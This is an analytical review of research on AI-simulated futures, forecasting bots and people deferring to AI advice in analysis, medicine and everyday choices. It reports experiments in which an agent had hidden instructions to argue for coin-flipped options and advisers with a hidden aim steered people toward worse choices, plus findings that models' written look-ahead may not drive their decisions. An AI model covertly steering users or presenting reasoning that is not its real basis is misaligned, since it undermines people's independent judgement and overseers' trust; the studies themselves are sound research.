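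## Simulated futures for life choices and policies

AI Consult could check a clinician's plan against medical guidelines, and doctors could later judge whether the plan was right. No guideline covers whether a particular 22-year-old should go to law school, and a university can't rehearse a shooting at its graduation ceremony with the real crowd. People facing such decisions have to imagine what would follow. Researchers have built systems that help by using language models to simulate the person's older self or the crowd.

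### Talking to an older self

For *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people in the United States aged 18 to 28. Each person named an important decision they were unsure about and two options they were considering. Most decisions were about education, work or moving somewhere new.

Participants described the life they hoped to have in 30 years, uploaded a photograph and recorded their voice. One program aged the face and another cloned the voice. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the memories of an older self who had chosen a given option, and answered the participant's questions as that older self.

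The researchers randomly divided people into five groups of 37 to 40. One group met only the self who had chosen A, another met only the self who had chosen B, and a third met both. A fourth group met both and a self who had taken option C, which the language model proposed after reading about the person's goals. For example, someone torn between medicine and engineering who loved teaching might meet a bioengineering professor. The fifth group, used for comparison, thought the decision over in their usual way. The conversations lasted about seven to ten minutes in total, and everyone stated their preferred option before and after.

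| Future selves people met | Change in preference | With future selves | Comparison group | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | Moved to A | 18% | 8% | No |
| B only | Moved to B | 15% | 5% | No |
| A and B | Switched to A or B | 34% | 11% | Yes |
| A, B and C | Chose the new option | 20% | 3% | Yes |

The first two differences could be due to chance. Seven of the 38 people who met only the A self moved to A, compared with three of the 37 in the comparison group. The researchers call these shifts significant in their abstract but only marginal in their results section.

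The result for option C is more interesting because it concerns options people overlook, which more calculation about A and B can't reveal. Eight of 40 people came to prefer an option they hadn't listed. But nobody suggested a third option to the comparison group, so the experiment can't show whether the talking portrait worked any better than a one-line suggestion on the screen would have.

### Changing a choice and improving it

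The experiment couldn't show that anyone chose better, because the researchers had no standard for a good choice. They recorded people's preferences minutes after the conversation and didn't follow them up. Trials of patient decision aids at least try to measure whether a choice fits the patient's values, but the main result of this experiment was that people changed their minds more often. Those who did also reported weaker intentions to follow through.

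The questionnaires asked how conflicted people felt about the decision, how much control they felt they had, and how connected they felt to their future self. On all three measures, the groups that met future selves improved no more than the group that only thought the decision over. Connection to the future self rose in every group, so a few minutes of deliberate thinking about the future may provide much of the benefit without any AI.

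### Why a vivid future persuades

The system made the memories positive whichever option the person took. Poonsiriwong and colleagues wanted people to see the best realistic version of each path without being told which was better. This treats the options equally, but it resembles a decision aid that lists the benefits of every treatment and leaves out the harms.

It also means that the system's persuasiveness doesn't show which option is better. The A and B selves each seemed to draw people towards their own option by about the same amount. If those shifts are real, the same method can make either option more attractive, whatever the person's prospects.

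Each detail added to a simulated future makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen as described. Suppose a simulated older self mentions tenure, financial security, a loving partner, a house with a porch and meaningful work, and each has an 80% chance of coming true if the ones before it do. The chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten such details, it would be about 11%. People often miss this and judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

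Participants said they most valued hearing about concrete achievements and how satisfied the older self was with life, more than a realistic face or an emotional connection. But the system invented the achievements, and a questionnaire alone gives it little basis for predicting them.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry about misuse. For example, a careers service with a paying partner could show vivid futures only for that partner's jobs, and users would hear the sales pitch in their own voice. The researchers recommend showing several paths by default and labelling each as one possible future.

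Showing one happy future per option hides the range of outcomes. NICE's statin decision aid presents 100 imagined futures, and a careers version could do the same, including older selves who left medical school in the second year in proportion to how many students do. For many life choices nobody has these figures, so even a varied set of futures would be guesswork.

### A simulated crowd

A policy affects many people who react to each other, so its effects are even harder to imagine. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that lets emergency planners change a simulated crowd's circumstances and watch what happens. The program simulated 12,278 people at an outdoor graduation ceremony.

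Each simulated person has a profile and a group of companions. A small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, chooses the person's destination and gives a reason. Ordinary software then moves everyone, spreads the fire or other threat, and accounts for crowding. The program calls the language model only when someone's circumstances change, such as when they hear an announcement or see smoke. This keeps most rounds of the simulation to about a second.

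A planner can reword an announcement, post more police, block a path or add an exit while the simulation runs. The planner can click on a simulated person to see their reasons and ask them questions. The planner can also go back to an earlier moment, try something else and compare the two outcomes.

Five emergency planners from one university team tested the program. Three of them had taken part in interviews that shaped its design. After a guided tornado exercise, each planned alone for a gunman at the ceremony. In total, they made 259 changes across 14 simulations. Three of the planners then worked on the same problem together.

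The team normally plans through meetings and discussion exercises. With WhatIf, the planners tended to try a change, look into why the simulated crowd reacted as it did, and revise the plan. One planner noticed people with accessibility needs crossing the whole stadium during a simulated shooting to reach the ramp, a problem the team hadn't raised in earlier exercises. The planners also debated whether to make any announcement during a shooting. When simulated people ignored another planner's announcement and headed for an exit near a fire, he realized he had been relying on his own expectations of where they would go.

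The discovery about the ramp is the most convincing benefit, partly because it barely depends on how well the program imitates people. Anyone can check it on a map of the stadium, whereas a comparison of deaths under two evacuation plans depends on how people behave when frightened.

### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

In WhatIf's simulated shooting, the simulated people gathered in orderly formations instead of scattering. A planner questioned them and found that they were trying to reach agreement within their groups before moving. Another planner found that different simulated people gave very similar answers, which raises the question of how much more planners can learn from simulating 12,000 people than from simulating 12.

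Li and colleagues present the program as a way to explore ideas and warn against treating its output as a forecast. They leave systematic checks of its realism to future work. They had no comparison group, so the planners might have found the ramp problem without the program, by studying a map for another hour. They don't report whether the university changed its real evacuation plan.

Simulated people can be more accurate when they are based on real ones. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and used the transcripts to create a simulated version of each person. On a standard social survey, the simulated versions matched the real people's answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80 of 100 answers, for example, the simulated version would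 match about 68. The team also ran five social-science experiments on the real and simulated people. Four produced the expected effect in both groups, and the fifth produced it in neither.

That is a strong result for surveys, but it doesn't transfer easily to WhatIf. Nobody interviewed the 12,278 people in the stadium, and what someone tells an interviewer may be a poor predictor of what they do when they hear gunfire.

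### Previewing what an AI agent will do

People increasingly let AI agents carry out tasks such as booking travel, while approving the important steps themselves. In *From Control to Foresight* (2026), He and Lim argue that this gives people control without foresight, because they see the next action but not its consequences. They propose that the agent first show the user several simulated outcomes.

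In one example, an agent wants to book a cheap flight with a one-hour connection. A user who sees only the price may approve it. A preview shows that this flight has a 30% risk of delay, while a later one costs $50 more and has no such risk. It also shows a flight to a different airport, which the user hadn't considered.

The choice of flight depends heavily on the 30% estimate. At that risk, the later flight is worth the extra $50 to anyone who would lose more than about $167 from a delay, since 30% of $167 is $50. If the true risk is 10%, the threshold is $500. A traveller who would lose $300 should therefore pay for the later flight if the risk is 30%, but keep the tight connection if it is 10%. If they were told 30% when the true risk was 10%, they would choose the wrong flight and still feel well informed.

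He and Lim made up these figures as an illustration and haven't tested the idea with users. They acknowledge that a language model's predictions about the results of its own actions may include invented details or be too optimistic. They add that a designer has to decide how far ahead to look, how many futures to show and in how much detail. Increasing any of these gives the user more to read. The proposal is easiest to trust where an agent can try an action on a copy of the real thing, such as by running new code on a test system.

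### How far language models look ahead

A language model can write a long account of what would happen next without using it to decide. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, with the version of four-in-a-row that researchers use to measure how far ahead people plan. They ran a tournament among 27 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They analysed the reasoning of only the 14 models that showed it in full, all of them versions of DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Llama, Qwen or GPT-OSS.

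For each turn, the researchers used GPT-5 to convert the reasoning into a decision tree of the moves it mentioned. Counting both players' moves, the deepest line in each tree reached 1.8 moves ahead on average, compared with four to six for people. The human figures are indirect estimates, so the comparison is rough. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to win rates.

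The researchers then tried to predict each model's choices from its tree. For every model with enough data, their predictions were better when they ignored everything after the first move. For three models, they also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When they put back only the passages about the move itself and its immediate result, the choice changed in less than 5% of turns. Putting back the passages about later moves made almost no further difference.

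So an agent's written look-ahead may not be the reason for its choice, though a user who reads a careful account of later consequences could easily assume that the agent weighed them. But Chen and colleagues studied only one game and tested models much weaker than today's. They also suggest that ignoring distant moves may be sensible for a model that often misjudges the positions they lead to.

### An accurate simulator that rarely helped

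*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models did better with access to a simulator. Before acting, a model could try any move in an exact copy of its surroundings. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way through a building, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes into place. The table shows the average success rate on these tasks and how often each model used the simulator at least once.

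| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | Over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

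Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the simulator, by a small margin, and six others did worse. Requiring the models to simulate every action lowered their scores further. Models that called the simulator many times on a task were also more likely to fail, probably because they were already stuck.

There were exceptions, such as GPT-5, whose success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%, so accurate foresight can help a model that uses it well. More often, the models got stuck in loops, kept planning without acting, or misread the simulator's output. Similarly, the AI agents in the beer game received correct stock figures and still ordered badly.

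Qian and colleagues also noticed that models often used simulation to confirm a guess, and they suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them instead. The same advice would suit a person who asks to meet only the future self they hope to become. The study had no human users, though, and people might use an accurate simulator better than these models did.

### Forecasting real events

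AI's record is much better on questions about real events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, holds contests between professional forecasters and bots built on language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots that season by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

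*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result from a separate benchmark that compares AI with people with outstanding forecasting records.

The tie applies to the best bots working as a team. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. The contest tests whole systems, including their instructions and news search methods, so it doesn't rank language models. In the spring season, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 with different search tools, and they scored about the same.

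These forecasting contests are the best evidence that AI can predict at least some of what people care about when making decisions about the future. The predictions can also be checked properly, because each question soon has an answer. The spring season alone had 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus.

Predictions about a choice between law school and medical school are harder to check. The person needs to know what would happen on each path but will take at most one, and the outcome may not be clear for 30 years. Good event forecasts could still help with parts of the decision, such as whether a city's rents are likely to rise. But matching professional forecasters on questions about the next few months gives little reason to trust what a simulated older self says about a marriage.

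### Following AI advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, of what happens when people consult a chatbot about personal decisions. The institute recruited 2,302 people, chosen to be representative of the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A control group talked with it about hobbies and interests.

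Two to three weeks later, 76% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. So did 60% of the control group, who had evidently received some suggestions too. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share from 74% to 78%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with minor ones.

Yet their well-being dipped for a while after the advice, and the later survey found no lasting difference between them and people who had chatted about hobbies. People whose chatbot had their personal details did report higher well-being than those whose chatbot didn't.

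The trial doesn't show that the advice was bad. The researchers screened every message for harmful advice and found that only 0.09% potentially contained any. Three weeks may also be too short for a new job or a better diet to affect someone's general well-being. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. Luettgau and colleagues also relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Still, the high rate at which people followed the advice isn't evidence that it helped them.

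People pay some attention to an AI's reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. This protects them somewhat against careless advice, but much less against a model that can write a good justification for either option.

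## Analysts and doctors who defer to AI

In two studies from 2026, data analysts and doctors mostly went along with an AI's opinions, even though the researchers had picked those opinions by coin flip or made them up. This is more surprising than many people following a chatbot's advice about their careers or relationships, because those people are mostly amateurs, while analysts and doctors have professional training. Employers and regulators also rely on professionals to check an AI's work and make the decisions that call for judgement.

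### Four choices with no right answer

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin. Fifty analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to evaluate an advice programme at a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or close it.

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese report on the trial, all the analysts had passed a test on causal inference, the methods for working out cause and effect from data. The report also states that the cooperative's board wanted to keep the programme only if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity.

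*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that each analyst had to make to get an estimate: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, which statistical method to use, whether to cover all the members or only the farms that had enrolled, and whether large farms should count for more. Experts could defend either option in each choice.

The first choice can matter a lot. Suppose the advice raises the average harvest from 10 tonnes per hectare to 10.6, and operating costs from $1,000 per hectare to $1,050. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only about 1%. Both figures are correct, but yield per hectare should matter more to a cooperative that is short of land, and yield per dollar to one that is short of cash.

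### How a coin flip reveals influence

Researchers usually measure overreliance by counting how often people follow a machine's wrong advice. That doesn't work when both options are defensible. Counting how often people agree with the machine doesn't work either, because they might have chosen the same option without it. If 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare anyway, an agent that always favours yield per hectare will agree with 80% of them without influencing anyone.

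Herdagdelen and colleagues therefore flipped a coin for each analyst and each choice to decide which option the agent would favour. Suppose again that 80% of analysts prefer yield per hectare and the agent has no influence. Analysts will agree with the agent 80% of the time when it favours yield per hectare and 20% when it favours yield per dollar, which averages 50%. Agreement reliably above 50% must come from the agent's influence.

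The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its assigned option, stay honest about the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

### How far the analysts followed

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. Experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change this, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report.

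The researchers also flipped a coin to decide which final recommendation the agent would favour. The agent's preference had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. By then the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, so the agent's opinion could influence them less.

But the four earlier choices had already shaped that estimate. Among the analysts who recommended expanding or closing the programme, the options assigned to the agent for those four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and the sample was small, so the 82% may be too high. The result is plausible, though, because each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points. Anyone who checked only whether the agent had swayed the final recommendation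 would have missed most of its influence.

### What they said afterwards

Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

This doesn't prove that the analysts were fooling themselves. The researchers asked them to justify their choices, and people who learn a good argument from a textbook usually repeat the argument without naming the textbook. An older experiment described by The Transmitter comes closer to showing self-deception. Researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The listed prices swayed both groups equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgement.

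Even if the analysts were sincere, their explanations would mislead a manager who took a signed report as evidence of independent judgement. Most of the explanations gave no sign that an AI agent had suggested the reasons.

### How far the trial applies

The agent had instructions to take sides, which could make it more insistent than an ordinary agent. KIberblick reports that the trial used a single task with artificial data, that the analysts were new to agriculture, and that nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know a field well may have firmer opinions about how to measure its productivity. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

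However, an agent that isn't told to take sides still favors some options. When the researchers ran one on the same task, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, it would therefore push most analysts in the same direction. If ten teams used this agent and agreed, a reader might take that as ten independent confirmations when it was closer to one.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

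The analysts' trial can't show whether people follow wrong advice from an AI, because none of the choices had a wrong option. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) used questions with right answers and deliberately made the AI's advice wrong nearly every time.

Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got almost all these questions wrong. After the first experiment, the researchers showed its recorded wrong answers instead of running it live.

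In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested the effect of money. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
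|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request, with much the same result.

With AI, people answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have missed questions they would have got right without it. People using AI were also much more confident. In the third experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

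In the fourth experiment, putting money at stake helped somewhat. People asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.3 when it wasn't, and they got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI, so they lost more money. On average, they got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

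### What wrong advice cannot tell us

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong so that they could measure the harm it did. If the advice had been good, following it would have been sensible, and fewer "I don't know" answers might have meant only that people knew more.

The same design can't show whether people would be better off declining more often in general. Suppose someone who is right 28% of the time on their own can consult an AI that is right 80% of the time. They should usually take its answer, so they would hardly ever say "I don't know", just like the people in these experiments, but their accuracy would nearly triple.

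Several newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered these film questions correctly, although they all failed the hardest one. The experiments therefore show how much harm deference does when the advice is bad, but provide little evidence of how often it is bad. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right would reduce how often people decline to answer by as much.

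Better tests would mix right and wrong advice in realistic proportions and check whether people can tell them apart. The participants here had little besides their own memories of the films to judge the advice by.

### Doctors who could see the results

Doctors in another study had more information, because they saw the outcome for each patient they treated. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited people online who said they were practising doctors, and analysed the answers of 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. The doctors imagined treating an invented disease with a new drug of unproven effectiveness.

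Each doctor saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give the drug and then learned at once whether the patient recovered. In fact, the labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered with or without it.

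At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients given it | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
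| Useless drug: patients given it | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The doctors treated more of the patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and they came to believe that the drug worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, their own decisions made the label look right. At the average treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the others, only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To notice this, a doctor had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

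That can't explain the second experiment, in which both groups recovered equally often. On average, a doctor would have seen about 24 of 35 treated patients recover and 18 of 25 untreated ones. Yet the doctors thought the drug worked fairly well, even for patients with the less favourable label.

Some of this has little to do with AI, because people often overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study with members of the public, where they hadn't presented the labels as the work of an AI. Neither experiment with doctors included a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert, so the experiments can't show whether doctors defer to AI in particular. In the first experiment, the doctors' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how they treated patients.

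The task was also far simpler than medicine, where doctors know a patient's history and have more than two options. The researchers didn't say whether anyone had tested the AI, and doctors usually have good reason to follow an established classification.

### Persuasion, effort or the first option offered

People might defer because the AI gives them good arguments, because checking takes effort, or because they accept the first reasonable option they see. Each explanation fits some of the evidence.

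Good arguments probably mattered in the analysts' trial. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and only about 7% of the time when it agreed. However, the agent stated its position first in 77% of decisions, so the 60% figure probably comes from a few dozen decisions at most.

An AI can also persuade people with bad arguments. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. They rated their options before and after talking to an AI adviser. Advisers with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points, and most people still called them helpful.

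Arguments can't be the whole explanation, though. The film model was instructed to answer briefly, and the doctors saw only a label. The model's answers and the label both had a strong effect with little argument behind them.

The idea that people defer to AI to **save effort** fits the film experiments better. When money was at stake, people asked the AI less often and got more answers right, so some could have done better from the start by trying harder. The analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of their decisions.

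In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports a similar trade-off among 20 professionals who used an AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and they finished less of the test. The study was small, and because participants chose how much to delegate, those who delegated most may have been the least able to do the test themselves.

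**Taking the first option** would be a form of satisficing, since both options were good enough and the agent usually spoke first. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number or proposal people hear pulls their later judgements towards it. But order can't explain every case, because some analysts switched after taking a side, and the advisers in Sabour's experiment shifted preferences that people had stated before hearing any advice.

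None of these studies varied whether the person or the AI went first, which would be the most direct test. My best guess is a mixture of the explanations, but the studies were not designed to separate them.

### When deferring is rational

Deferring to an adviser is the best policy if the adviser is right more often than you are and you can't tell when it is wrong. Many people don't defer enough. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, even though averaging the two opinions would have been more accurate. The clinicians who used AI Consult in Kenya often failed to act properly on sound warnings.

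By this standard, the people in the film experiments were less foolish than their scores suggest. A right answer won 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made money on average whenever the chance of being right was above 50%. People who had AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100, so answering was usually sensible given what they believed. Their mistake was to trust this AI on these questions. This defence is weaker for anyone who remembered the right answer but abandoned it.

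The doctors had evidence against the AI, so the defence depends on how strong that evidence was. Suppose a doctor in the first experiment starts 90% sure that the label means something, then treats 17 "less sensitive" patients and sees 12 recover. If she took the label to mean that only 30% of them would recover with the drug, instead of 70%, those recoveries should cut her confidence in it to about 2%. If she took it to mean that 50% would recover, she should still be about 67% sure, because with only 17 patients, random variation makes the smaller difference hard to rule out.

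The instructions didn't specify how large the difference was supposed to be, so a doctor who expected a modest one could reasonably have kept some trust in the label. The doctors' two ratings did differ only modestly, by about 19 points. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may have been appropriate when the disease was unfamiliar, but they argue that the ratings should still have reflected the recoveries more closely. The second experiment supports them, because trusting the label doesn't justify believing that a useless drug works.

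The analysts' best reason to defer to the agent is that it seems to have prevented serious mistakes. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. But the 11 people who worked without AI had chosen to do so, so they may have differed from the others in skill or experience.

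Even if the agent writes better code than the analysts, that is no reason to let it decide what productivity means, because it can't be more reliable than they are on a question that has no right answer. An analyst might reply that both options are defensible, so another half-hour spent choosing would be wasted. By the standard of resource rationality, that is reasonable if the analyst only wants a defensible report.

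It is less reasonable from the board's point of view. In the invented example, choosing yield per hectare would save the programme and choosing yield per dollar would close it. A real board would know whether its farms were short of land or cash, while the analyst and the agent might not. If the report gave only one figure, the board wouldn't know there had been a choice.

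## When computed consequences help and when they replace judgement

The analysts' AI agent did much more than the points in the flight game did, but it is much less clear that its effect was an improvement. The table compares the main cases of machine help by what the computer worked out, what people saw, what information each had and which outcome changed.

| Case | What the computer worked out | What people saw | Who knew what | What changed |
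|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight game | The exact long-term value of each flight | One number per flight | Both had the map, but only the computer could follow every route | Players earned more |
| Wildfire game | How much forest each move would probably lose | A shortened list of moves | Both saw the same forest | Less forest burned |
| Patient decision aids | The chances of benefit and harm | Counts per 100 people | The aid contained the odds, and patients knew what they valued | Patients knew more, and more choices matched their values |
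| Monsoon forecasts | When the rains would start | A range of dates, or weekly probabilities | Forecasters knew more about the weather, and farmers knew their land and savings | Farmers changed what they planted and spent |
| AI Consult | Likely errors in the patient's record | A colour and a suggested action | The model had the guidelines, and clinicians could examine the patient | Doctors gave the records better ratings |
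| Simulated older selves | An invented life for each option | A conversation with a talking portrait | People knew their own lives, and the computer had no special knowledge of their future | People changed their minds more often |
| Analysts' AI agent | An analysis that favoured options picked by coin flip | Arguments and working code | Neither knew what the board cared about most | Analysts mostly chose the agent's options |

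Only the two games show a clear gain in what people were trying to achieve. Both games have a score that defines success, and the computer had either the exact rules or a simulator that followed them. With decision aids, forecasts and AI Consult, the clearest gains were in earlier steps, such as what patients knew or what clinicians wrote down. Apart from one small trial of a knee aid, there was little sign that people ended up healthier or richer. The older selves and the analysts' agent changed people's choices, but nobody can tell whether the new choices were better.

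The cases differ in so many ways that we can't tell from them which difference matters. Comparing many experiments gives a better idea.

### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments scored performance in different units, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

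On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. They did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the typical experiment did not find complementarity.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same screen layout for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

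Combining people and AI also worked worse for choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27) than for creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19, though this could be due to chance). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference. In over 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task.

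Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for newer experiments with generative AI, read them and extracted the results. By 26 October 2026 they had included 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked by hand only 30 at each stage. But the new studies hardly overlap with the old ones, so the repeated pattern is fairly convincing.

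A negative g doesn't always mean the person should leave the decision to the AI. The law may require a human decision, and an organization may not know in advance whether its staff or its AI will do better. The experiments also scored performance on tasks with an agreed measure of success, and a choice between two careers has no such measure.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

People can learn when to trust an AI only if they find out when it was wrong, and most of the experiments did not give them this information. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people made about 30 decisions in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten papers included any condition with such feedback.

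Combinations of a person and an AI had an average g of 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, compared with the better of the two alone, though the difference between these averages is uncertain. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers: g was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. When the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

This makes sense if an explanation is something to test. Suppose an AI reports that it identified a bird by its beak. Someone who learns the right answer can discover that the AI is unreliable when the beak is in shadow. If they never learn the right answer, the explanation may only make the AI sound convincing.

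The evidence is still weak. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 comparisons, and its uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that assign feedback at random.

Feedback doesn't guarantee learning, either. The doctors who treated imaginary patients saw every outcome and still believed in a meaningless label. Many real decisions, such as when to sow or which career to choose, provide little feedback.

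### A thousand cases

An example shows why people often do better with an AI's help but still worse than the AI alone. Suppose a person and an AI each judge the same 1,000 cases, and the person then sees the AI's answer to each and decides whether to switch to it. She switches in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right and in 40% of those where only she is right.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Cases in which she switches | Right in the end |
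|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Only the person | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Only the AI | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | 780 |

Alone, she gets 700 right and the AI gets 800. With its help she gets 780, which is 80 more than she gets alone but 20 fewer than the AI. She can tell to some extent when the AI is right, because she switches to its answer more often when she should. She still does worse than the AI because she overrules it 140 times and is right in 60 of those cases and wrong in 80.

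Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this comparison determines whether people beat the AI, provided they keep any answer on which they and the AI agree. They must be right more often than wrong when they overrule it. In the example, she would have to switch in more than 70% of the cases where only the AI is right, without switching more often in the others.

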